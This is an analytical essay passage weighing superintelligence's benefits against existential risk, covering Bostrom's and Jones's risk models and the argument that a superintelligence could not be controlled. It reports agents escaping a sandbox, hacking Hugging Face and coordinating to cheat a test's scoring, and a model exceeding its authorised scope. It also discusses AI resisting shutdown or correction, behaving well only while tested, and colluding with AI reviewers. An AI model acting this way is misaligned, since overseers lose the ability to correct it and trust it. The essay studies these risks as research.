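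He still expects biology to speed up enormously. He thinks more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s that CRISPR was part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general.

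Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and so fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He is very sceptical that it could fit a century into one year, because some experiments can't start until others have finished. He expects the results to include eliminating most cancer and extending the human lifespan to about 150 years.

CRISPR is good evidence that some discoveries only need someone to make the right connection. It is weaker evidence of how many such discoveries there are, since people remember the neglected ideas that worked and forget the ones that would have failed. Scientists who succeed repeatedly may do so partly because they have the best laboratories.

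People's habits, another of Amodei's limits, reduced the benefit of AI Consult in Kenya, where clinical officers left much of its good advice unused. Amodei answers that medicine has an unusually good record of using new treatments once they exist. That is true of drugs and vaccines, but advice seems easier to ignore.

He is less confident about poverty, because intelligence may be less able to fix corruption and weak institutions than to cure disease. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. He sees no strong reason to think AI will advance peace or democracy, since it can help both sides in a conflict. He mentions energy only in passing, so his case is mainly about disease. He also runs a company that sells AI, and he admits his predictions are guesses.

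### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

The benefits of extra intelligence are easiest to show in mathematics, because a mathematician doesn't have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and organised the results into 372 groups. Very roughly, one problem in eleven led to something OpenAI thought worth publishing.

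IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The claimed results include a solution to the free group factor problem, which mathematicians had failed to solve since the 1940s.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* explains that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one paper and affected two related ones, and that the company also revised 14 others. These 17 faulty papers include only those whose faults came to light almost immediately.

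OpenAI supplied many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. A mistake like the sign error would very probably fail that check, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the Lean version states the right problem. Major results without a Lean proof can take experts months or years to review. An independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release said the manuscripts included solutions to "hundreds" of open questions. IBTimes Australia reports that the panel has not endorsed the findings.

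Even a correct proof is of limited use if nobody can follow it. *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (24tv.ua, 2026) summarises an article from The Conversation in which a senior mathematician tried to read a manuscript on a problem that had long interested him. He found it so unclear that he would have rejected it immediately as a journal reviewer.

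The same report covers a dispute about credit. In September, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, accused the company of gaining access to their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denies this. If the accusation is true, some of the intelligence behind that result was human, but that wouldn't explain the hundreds of results that followed in October.

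If even half of the manuscripts hold up, that will be strong evidence that a shortage of intelligence was limiting progress in mathematics and that machines can relieve it. People who can check and explain the proofs would then be the scarce resource. Biology would probably speed up less, because an idea about a disease still has to be tested in a laboratory and then in a clinical trial. OpenAI's model was also answering questions that somebody had given it. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed at deciding for themselves how to pursue an open question.

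### Problems that intelligence may not solve

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for a forthcoming book on AI ethics, challenges the idea that people should accept serious harm now in the hope that superintelligence will repair it later. It cites a 2024 news report in which Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said people should commit fully to building AI data centres because they would not meet their climate goals anyway.

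According to the chapter, a machine with every possible mental ability might solve any solvable problem, but nobody knows how to build one, and its calculations might take too long to be useful. A more limited machine is easier to imagine, but it might lack the abilities the problem requires. Poverty and climate change also persist largely because many people and governments act in their own short-term interest. A solution may not exist, because it would have to persuade them to act differently, be morally acceptable to everyone and arrive in time.

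The point about persuasion is strong, and Amodei concedes much of it. But technology can reduce how much persuasion is needed. A country that refuses to make sacrifices for the climate might still switch to clean energy if it became much cheaper than coal. The argument also applies much less to disease, since a cancer drug can work without any change in how governments treat each other.

The choice between an all-powerful machine and one that is too limited leaves out many possibilities. A machine could be better at biology than every living biologist without having every conceivable mental ability. The chapter is right that fluent language doesn't guarantee scientific creativity, but the mathematics manuscripts are more direct evidence of creativity than fluency is. The chapter's conclusion about climate change is stronger, because warming from data centres is a known harm, and a vague hope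 that a later machine will reverse it is a poor reason to accept that harm.

François Chollet, a researcher who specialises in measuring AI's abilities, raises a more general doubt in posts quoted by Noahpinion, an economics blog. He suggests that increasing intelligence is less like making a tower taller than like making a ball rounder, because once the ball is nearly round, more work makes little difference. He accepts that individual people aren't yet at the limit. Stockfish's rating lead over Carlsen shows that chess had plenty of room above the best humans, but chess players can see the whole board. Doctors and economists often lack the information that would settle a question, however clever they are.

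### Other threats to human survival

Superintelligence might also protect people from dangers unrelated to it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that a world without superintelligence also faces existential risks, which are risks that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's future. He argues that these risks will probably grow as people develop other powerful technologies. An aligned superintelligence could help countries avoid war, counter new biological weapons and warn governments about the likely consequences of their decisions.

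This argument is reasonable for an aligned superintelligence whose makers have good intentions. A less friendly government could use similar AI to design the weapons. Bostrom warns that systems slightly less general than humans might spread the ability to make biological weapons, or raise the stakes between rival countries enough to start a war. So the argument is most persuasive to someone who expects AI to reach that dangerous stage anyway and wants a stronger defence soon afterwards, and much less so to someone who thinks governments could stop AI before then.

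### The break-even risk

Bostrom begins with a simple choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it, and he considers only the interests of people who are alive today. Let $L_0$ be their average remaining life expectancy without superintelligence, and $L_1$ their remaining life expectancy if it succeeds. Let $p$ be the probability that it kills everyone at once. Launching it gives people $(1-p)L_1$ years on average, so they can expect to live longer with it than without it if

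$$p < 1 - \frac{L_0}{L_1}$$

He sets $L_0$ at 40 years, roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the age of the average person. For $L_1$, he supposes that better medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That makes $L_1$ about 1,400 years (1/0.0007) and the break-even risk 97%.

The other rows below apply the same formula to smaller gains. The last column shows the results if people value each extra year less than the one before. For this, Bostrom uses a measure from health economics in which doubling a person's remaining years multiplies the total value of those years by about 1.7 instead of 2.

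| Remaining years if it succeeds | What this would mean | Break-even risk | Break-even risk if later years count for less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | People stop ageing | 97% | 93% |
| 120 | A 30-year-old lives to 150, as Amodei suggests | 67% | 56% |
| 80 | People have twice as many years left | 50% | 40% |
| 50 | People gain ten years | 20% | 15% |

How much risk is justified depends mostly on how much longer people would live. Someone who expects superintelligence to add ten years should accept a risk of no more than 20%, while someone who expects it to end ageing should accept almost any risk. Even a small chance of ending ageing greatly raises the acceptable risk. If a successful superintelligence has a 1% chance of giving people 1,400 more years and otherwise adds nothing, the average remaining life is about 54 years and the break-even risk is 25%. With a 10% chance, the break-even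 risk is 77%. Nobody has good evidence about whether the true chance is closer to 1% or 10%, or far higher than either.

Improving the quality of life would also raise the break-even risk. If people gained only ten years of life, the break-even risk would be 20%, but if life also became twice as good, it would be 60%.

At the break-even risk for 80 years, the choice is a coin toss that either doubles a person's remaining life or kills them immediately. Bostrom admits that few people would take that bet. He attributes their reluctance to risk aversion, but his adjustment for it lowers the break-even risk only to 40%, which is probably still much more than most people would accept. If so, the formula doesn't describe what people want, even when they think only of themselves.

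The break-even figure also leaves out how the deaths would be distributed. Bostrom notes that $p$ can stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill, so the formula gives the same result for a 20% chance that everyone dies as for the certain death of one person in five. Most people would be horrified by a proposal to kill 1.6 billion people so that the rest could live ten years longer.

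Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette. He is right that doing nothing isn't safe, since about 170,000 people die every day. But surgical patients normally decide for themselves whether to have the operation.

### What a year's delay costs

Besides building superintelligence now or never building it, people could wait while researchers make it safer, but some of them would die in the meantime. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population.

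Suppose that the risk is 10% today and that success would give people 1,400 years. Launching now gives them an average of 1,260 years (0.9 × 1,400). If they wait a year, they have a 99.2% chance of surviving it, which adds slightly less than a year of ordinary life on average, and then they face whatever risk remains. Waiting is better if the year's work reduces the risk by more than about 0.65 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.3%.

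Bostrom's own model makes waiting look more harmful because it uses a constant yearly death rate of 2.5%, which gives people an average of 40 more years to live. At this rate, a year's delay has to reduce the risk by about 2.2 percentage points to be worthwhile. But most people alive today are fairly young and will probably die decades from now, so a constant rate puts far too many of their deaths in the next few years.

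The difference matters a great deal for the best launch date. If $m_0$ is the death rate before launch, $m_1$ the much lower rate afterwards, and $r$ the rate at which safety research reduces the risk, Bostrom's solution amounts to launching once the risk has fallen to

$$P^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}$$

If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, $r$ is about 0.105. People should then launch once the risk falls to about 19% under Bostrom's death rate, or about 6% under the actual death rate.

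| Risk today | Best wait at a 2.5% death rate | Best wait at a 0.8% death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 4 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 19 years |

The longer waits in the last column are somewhat too long, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age. The shorter ones should be about right. Bostrom's conclusion that the best delay is usually modest still holds if a decade counts as modest. But at a 10% risk, whether people should launch at once or keep working for about four years depends on which death rate is used.

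How long to wait also depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk of a catastrophe. The longest delays make sense when progress is slow but steady. Waiting is pointless if research makes almost no difference, and a short wait is enough if it works very quickly. Nobody has measured how fast the risk is falling, or shown that it is falling at all.

In a more detailed model, Bostrom separates the years before anyone can build AI smarter than humans from the period between building it and using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then test the real thing and use it to help them. He therefore recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly at first and pausing near the end, for months or perhaps a few years.

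This depends on the leading company being able and willing to stop when it is most tempted to continue. Bostrom notes that the leader is currently no more than a few months ahead, so a company that paused alone could soon fall behind. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. For example, research might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, or a temporary ban might become permanent. Because of these complications, he does not claim that his results support any particular policy.

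The best launch date also differs from person to person. An 85-year-old or someone with a fatal illness may die during a ten-year delay, while a healthy teenager can easily wait. Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch. But people don't always see their own interests this way. Haggstrom is 58, so a long delay would be worse for him than for most people, yet in *Full speed ahead* he calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

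A medical breakthrough could make a longer delay much less harmful. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, without help from superintelligence. Most of them could then expect to be alive in 50 years, and it might make sense to spend those years making AI safer. He thinks the breakthrough could come from more limited AI. As such systems get better at medicine, the case for hurrying towards superintelligence weakens.

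### People who don't exist yet

All of these figures count only the deaths of people now alive, but extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Some philosophers think this is the worst thing about extinction, while others doubt that anyone can harm a person by failing to create them. Bostrom deliberately leaves the question out of his 2026 paper.

He had reached a very different conclusion in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), which counts future people. As he now summarises it, even a very long delay in developing technology can in theory be the best choice if it lowers existential risk. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a year's delay would lose only a billionth of that time, while extinction would lose nearly all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of up to ten million years.

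This argument favours safety over speed, but it doesn't favour giving up superintelligence forever, because something else might destroy people while they wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the danger of launching AI with the danger that builds up during a delay. On this approach, people should keep waiting as long as another year's delay reduces the risk from the launch by more than it adds in other risks.

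Suppose again that the risk from AI is 10%, and that other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year. A year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by more than 0.09 percentage points, about a seventh of the reduction required when only present people's lives count. If the other dangers were ten times greater, the delay would have to reduce the risk by more than 0.9 points, and counting future people would favour an earlier launch instead. So the claim that superintelligence would protect people from other threats matters most to those who care about the distant future, and its strength depends on how large those threats are, which nobody knows precisely.

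Binder finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. He also worries that it would be rational for selfish people to accept a higher risk, because someone who cares only about their own survival counts the end of humanity as the loss of one life, and may not live long enough to benefit from a careful delay.

### How much risk extra wealth is worth

Superintelligence might make people much richer without making them live much longer. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, examines this case in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. People can run it for as long as they like, then switch it off and keep their higher incomes. He says the risk figures are "completely made up" and uses them to show what the decision depends on.

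In the United States, economists typically value a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. This multiple rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar is worth less to them while their lives are worth at least as much. Jones shows that people should keep running the AI until

$$v(c) = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

Here $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption, $c$, while $g$ is the growth rate and $\delta$ is the yearly risk of extinction. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the right-hand side is 10, so people should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption instead of six.

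How soon they reach that point depends on $\gamma$ (gamma), which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. If $\gamma$ is 1, doubling a person's income adds the same amount to their wellbeing whether they are rich or poor. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if it is 3, a quarter as much.

| $\gamma$ | How long to run the AI | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
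|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

The same AI could therefore justify a one-in-three chance of extinction or a one-in-fifty chance, depending on how much people enjoy becoming very rich. When $\gamma$ is 2 or more, wealth can improve a life only up to a limit. In Jones's model with $\gamma$ at 2, a year of life today is worth 6 units of wellbeing and a year with infinite consumption would be worth only 7, so even an AI that guaranteed infinite consumption would justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction.

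The yearly risk matters just as much. If it were 2% instead of 1%, the right-hand side of the equation would be 5. A year of American life is already worth more than that, so people should never switch the AI on, whichever value of $\gamma$ in the table is right. Experts can't come close to telling a 1% yearly risk from a 2% one.

Jones's caution applies to a rich country. Someone who can barely afford food gains far more from extra consumption and might reasonably accept a greater risk, which is also why Bostrom expects the poor to prefer an earlier launch. Longer lives also change the result, because each extra dollar adds less as people get richer, while Jones counts a death prevented by better medicine in the same units as a death caused by AI. If AI greatly reduced ordinary mortality, even his cautious versions could justify a large existential risk. His model and Bostrom's therefore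 both depend on whether superintelligence would let people live much longer. Amodei's essay gives reasons to hope so, but the mathematics manuscripts can't show it.

Jones also assumes that the yearly risk stays the same, so a pause can't make the AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends the model to allow for safety gains from a pause, and a later correction to his code shows that some delay is best in certain cases. Jones's assumption that people can switch the AI off whenever they choose is more doubtful. The total risk in the table is only 4% because they switch it off after four and a half years. If they couldn't, and the yearly risk stayed at 1%, the total would pass 33% after about 40 years and keep rising, however much they valued their extra income.

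## The case that it could not be controlled

Jones made up his risk figures, and Bostrom let readers choose their own value for $p$, the probability that superintelligence kills everyone. People who think this probability is high rely mainly on the argument that nobody could control a machine far smarter than its makers.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell compares people who build machines smarter than themselves to the ancestors of gorillas, which millions of years ago also gave rise to the line that led to humans. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide. Russell doubts that people would keep control over their own future if they built such machines.

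The comparison shows what is at stake, but it leaves out some large human advantages. Gorillas did not design people, choose what people would want or test them first. The full argument has to explain why these advantages would not be enough, and it needs five premises:

1. A system can be highly capable and have almost any goal.
2. Most goals give a capable system reasons to gain resources and to avoid being switched off.
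3. Training does not reliably produce the goal that the makers intended.
4. People cannot check the work of a system that far exceeds them.
5. A failure at that level may be irreversible.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the strong form of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mean the title almost literally, at least for a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods. They don't expect the machine to kill people out of hatred. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, quotes Yudkowsky's comparison with builders who put up a skyscraper on top of an ant heap without trying to kill the ants. A weaker form says only that the premises are likely enough to make the risk serious.

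### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the first premise the orthogonality thesis because he pictures intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, along which possible minds can vary freely. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A machine could excel at all three with no goal except counting the grains of sand on one island.

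Bostrom argues that even if moral truths exist, a very intelligent machine might not act on them, though many people's first reaction is that it would. The machine might know them but have a stronger desire for something else, or it might plan superbly but lack the faculty that lets people grasp them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain on every day except Tuesday, and would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan his week as cleverly as anyone.

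In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis. One of his examples is AIXI, a theoretical agent that could have essentially any goal. AIXI would also get the highest possible score under Legg and Hutter's formula, which adds up rewards regardless of what they are for.

The premise is probably true, but it only means that a brilliant machine with a terrible goal is possible. Bostrom also wrote that a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one whose goal is human welfare. This was a reasonable guess in 2012, when many people imagined that programmers would write the goal. It is much less obvious for a language model, because it learns from an enormous amount of human writing and nobody knows how to write a goal into it directly. Whether a bad goal is likely depends on what training does.

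### Resources and the off switch

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that all advanced AI systems would probably share certain "basic drives" unless their designers counteracted them. Bostrom develops the idea but dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He points out that people have no drive to file a tax return, but most file one anyway to avoid trouble.

His examples follow from simple reasoning about means and ends. An agent can't finish its task if it is switched off, so almost any task gives it a reason to stay on. It is also less likely to achieve its current goal if someone replaces that goal, so it has a reason to resist correction. Better technology and more resources would help with nearly any task. Even a modest goal may not limit what the agent does. After making exactly 32 paperclips, an agent with nothing else to pursue could keep checking the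 count with more and more equipment.

But such reasons can be outweighed, and Bostrom lists many exceptions. Resources take effort to acquire, and rivals may already hold them. An agent might let others change its goals in order to win their trust. The reason to keep running applies only to goals that extend into the future, so a system that answers one question and stops would gain nothing by surviving. Defenders of the argument reply that companies are building agents for longer and longer tasks, and that longer tasks give an agent more reason to avoid interruption.

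Russell proposes building machines that try to satisfy people's preferences while remaining unsure what those preferences are. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which he wrote with three colleagues, shows why such a machine would leave its off switch alone. Suppose a machine has a plan with a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead without asking is worth 2 points on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), and doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine proposes the plan and the owner switches it off whenever the plan is bad, the average is 6 points (0.6 × 10). A machine that tries to do what is best for its owner will therefore ask first and leave the switch working.

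This assumes that the owner can recognise a bad plan. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, whether the plan is good or bad, the value of asking falls to

$$0.6 \times 10\,(1-e) - 0.4 \times 10\,e = 6 - 10e$$

When $e$ is above 0.4, asking is worth less than 2 points, and the machine would serve its owner better by going ahead without asking. A person who understood nothing about the plan and decided by tossing a coin would have an error rate of 0.5. So the safeguard is weakest for the plans that people can't understand. It also works only if somebody has managed to train the machine to pursue what is best for its owner.

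### What training produces

Training adjusts a network according to its outputs. If two goals would lead to the same outputs on every training example, training can't favour the one the developers intended.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI with human evolution. People evolved a taste for sweet things because sugar supplied energy, and then invented sweeteners that supply almost none. Someone who knew only that natural selection had favoured eating energy-rich food would probably not have predicted diet cola. In their view, an AI's eventual goals could be just as loosely related to what its makers rewarded.

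Training has so far worked better than this comparison suggests. Language models usually do roughly what a user means, without the disastrous literalness of Russell's climate example. Engineers can also examine a network, change the training and try again, which nobody did for human evolution. And the goal might not need to be exactly right, because a machine with a roughly decent goal might still leave people quite well off.

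The defenders answer that good behaviour is weak evidence when the system can tell it is being tested. Bostrom describes a machine that cooperates with people because cooperation serves its goal. If circumstances change so that destroying them would serve that goal better, the machine's behaviour changes at once, even though its goal is the same.

This reply is almost too powerful, because it can be used to explain away any amount of good behaviour. Researchers can still look for inconsistencies, such as a model that acts differently when it appears to be unobserved, and they can study what happens inside the network. Neither method is reliable enough yet to show whether a system much more capable than today's has the intended goal. This premise is probably the most important of the five, since a superintelligence that really had the intended goal would be much less dangerous even if nobody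 could check its work.

### Checking work that people can't do

The grandmasters in Manheim's example, who would have rated a chess engine's winning moves poorly, illustrate the fourth premise. So does the mathematician who couldn't follow one of OpenAI's manuscripts on a problem that had long interested him.

However, checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. A computer can verify a Lean proof that no human could have written. People could also use a weaker AI they trust to check a stronger one's work, or have several systems look for one another's mistakes. People already supervise experts whose work they don't fully understand, by getting second opinions and tracking their results.

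These methods work best when someone can state exactly what a correct answer would be. Nobody can write a formal statement of "this plan for the economy leaves people in charge ten years from now", and waiting ten years to find out would be too late. AI reviewers help only if they are trustworthy and don't collude with the system they review. The premise is too sweeping, because people could check some of a superintelligence's work very well. But they might not be able to check its long-term plans, which matter most for control.

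### Failures that people can't correct

Engineers made aircraft safe partly by investigating crashes. Yudkowsky and Soares think this approach fails for superintelligence, because the first system able to take control from people would also be the first real test of whether safety methods work on such a system. If the methods failed, nobody would get a second try. People might all die, or they might survive with no way to regain control.

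One difficulty with this argument is that AI has improved unevenly and in many small steps, so weaker systems would probably misbehave first. An attempt to take control that came too early would fail and alert everyone. Other AI systems might also help people resist. Defenders of the argument accept that there may be warnings, but doubt that companies would slow down enough in response, or that a fix for a weak system's misbehaviour would work on a much stronger one.

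Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

Someone can doubt much of this argument and still conclude that the risk is large. A person who accepts the premises about goals and resources, and gives each of the other three an even chance, would put the probability that all are true at 12.5% if those three were independent. They probably aren't, because people who can't check a system's work are also less likely to notice that its training went wrong, and this would raise the figure. The calculation assumes that somebody builds a superintelligence and that it acts as an agent. It doesn't support the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares, which requires very high confidence in every step.

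### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

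This is good evidence for the premise about training. The testers wanted to measure the agents' skill, but the agents pursued the score by means nobody intended. Breaking into another company to get a better score also resembles the behaviour Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, although one incident can't show that most goals would lead to it.

The incident bears less directly on whether people can check a superior system's work. The OpenAI researchers who ran the test did not know about the break-in while it was happening, according to a *Bloomberg* report cited by Insider.gr, which also mentions gaps in the company's testing procedures. But investigators could later reconstruct what the agents had done, so the failure was more one of attention than of understanding. The incident does not affect the premise about irreversible failure, because people discovered the attack and dealt with it.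 It also has almost no bearing on the more abstract question of whether a superintelligence could have any goal at all.

In September, OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The case supports both sides, because training had again failed to produce the intended behaviour, but the company caught the problem before public release. It shows that testing can catch a model that misbehaves during tests, but not what would happen with a model able to behave well until the tests were over.

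In September, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in its own model as low. This is some evidence against an immediate catastrophe, though the company was judging its own product. It is little evidence about superintelligence, since people can still study the present model and switch it off. The same month, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. The two judgements are compatible if most of the danger comes from systems that don't exist yet.

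### Power, permissions and institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the assumption behind all five premises. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that people get their power more from their tools and institutions than from the intelligence of any one brain. People ten thousand years ago had much the same brains as people today but could do far less. On this view, what an AI can do depends on where people deploy it and what they give it access to, and organisations usually take years or decades to adopt a new technology in important work.

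Control then looks like ordinary engineering. A company can give a system only the permissions it needs, log what it does, keep a person in charge of dangerous steps and build in fail-safes, all without being certain of the system's goals. Narayanan and Kapoor also find it implausible that anyone would hand great power to a machine that had not proved reliable at smaller tasks. AI Consult in Kenya fits their account well because the clinical officers could ignore its advice, and often did, even though the advice was mostly good.

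The agents that broke into Hugging Face, however, gained access that nobody had given them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that better security would have stopped them, and it might have. But a defence that depends on having no exploitable flaws becomes harder to maintain as AI systems get better at finding them, and GPT-6 Cyber had already found hundreds of new ones in the Linux kernel.

People may also hand over power willingly. David Krueger, who runs a non-profit focused on large-scale risks from AI, told the L.A. Times in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people increasingly delegate decisions to AI, including whom to kill in a war, and so give it more and more power as it automates the economy. Slow adoption gives people time to notice problems, but they might still be unable to take the power back. A system that had run a country's electricity grid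 well for ten years would be hard to remove even if people began to distrust it.

The Conversation asked five Australian researchers whether AI poses an existential risk, and two of them, Snoswell and Shafiabady, disagreed. Snoswell argues that all AI risks come from human choices, so people should focus on improving institutions and oversight. Shafiabady fears that more capable AI will erode human control. Snoswell's claim is true in a sense, but building a machine that nobody can control would also be a human choice. His point therefore does little to show that a catastrophe won't happen, though it helps to decide who should prevent one.

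### Whether the argument assumes too much

Newport complains instead that Yudkowsky goes straight to the dangers of superintelligence without explaining how anyone would build it. He compares this to giving a talk at a bioethics conference on how to fence in a cloned Tyrannosaurus when nobody can clone one. He says that believers, when pressed, almost always fall back on what amounts to Good's intelligence explosion, which he calls a rhetorical trick.

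None of the five premises is that superintelligence is coming. The argument is conditional, so anyone who uses it to call for urgent action needs a further premise about timing. But the desirability question is conditional too. People can ask whether they should build a machine without knowing whether they can, particularly when several large companies say they are trying.

In the comments under Newport's essay, a safety researcher who is sceptical of language models replies, roughly, that it would be sensible to discuss fences if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning a Tyrannosaurus and the sceptics among them expected it to take fifteen years instead of five. He also argues that human brains prove general intelligence is physically possible, and that computer chips could run the same abilities faster and in more copies. Another commenter answers that knowing something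 is physically possible is little help in predicting when it will happen. This commenter adds that mind-reading should be possible too, and that people have wrongly predicted that self-driving cars and fusion power were about to arrive.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence. He argues that a system trained mainly on text lacks an adequate model of the physical world and can't plan well. If he is right, today's models won't grow into superintelligence, and people have more time. His argument doesn't refute any of the five premises, which apply to a superintelligence of any design. LeCun is working on a different approach that he hopes will go further, and the commenter counts him among the sceptics who still find superintelligence plausible within 20 years.

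Some of Newport's evidence is out of date. He wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce anything beyond simple demonstration programs, but an OpenAI system has since beaten every human finalist at AtCoder. His doubt that AI can build better AI on its own is better supported. Scientific American notes that people still set the goals, design the experiments and decide which changes count as progress. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed at much the same kind of judgement.

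### What researchers expect

Surveys of AI researchers show whether the control argument persuades people who know the technology, though not whether it is sound. The longest-running series comes from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported the 2023 round. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reported the newest round, which researchers had answered in December 2024. In both rounds, AI Impacts asked how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

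*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) instead asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the answers into categories.

| Survey | When researchers answered | Response rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 15% | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 10% | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
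| O’Donovan and colleagues | June and July 2024 | 4% to 8%, depending on who counts as a respondent | 3% named existential risk |

The doubling of the median overstates how much opinion changed. The mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 51% of the 2024 respondents answered 10% or more, combining three versions of the question. With the sample split so evenly, a small change in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

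A median also hides how much the researchers disagree. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

These figures also cover more than extinction. The question includes a permanent loss of human power, which people could survive, and it leaves the cause of the catastrophe open. A researcher who expected a dictator to use AI to rule forever could reasonably have given a high number while rejecting every premise of the control argument.

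AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and about nine in ten did not reply. Those who worry about catastrophe may have been more likely to reply. The bias could also run the other way, because researchers at the leading AI companies publish less than they used to and are probably underrepresented. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much the choice of respondents can matter, since the median answer to a similar question was about 50% among people who had chosen to attend a public event at Harvard.

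The 3% in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey doesn't contradict a median of 10%, because someone could expect a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. O'Donovan and colleagues also put a further 4% of answers, about alignment and control, in a separate category. Even so, most people who firmly believed that AI had a 10% chance of ending human civilisation would probably mention it first. Many of AI Impacts' respondents may have given a number because someone asked for one. O'Donovan and colleagues similarly argue that asking researchers for a probability hides how uncertain they are. AI Impacts, in its *FAQ*, defends its own survey as better designed, with a higher response rate and more effort to avoid bias.

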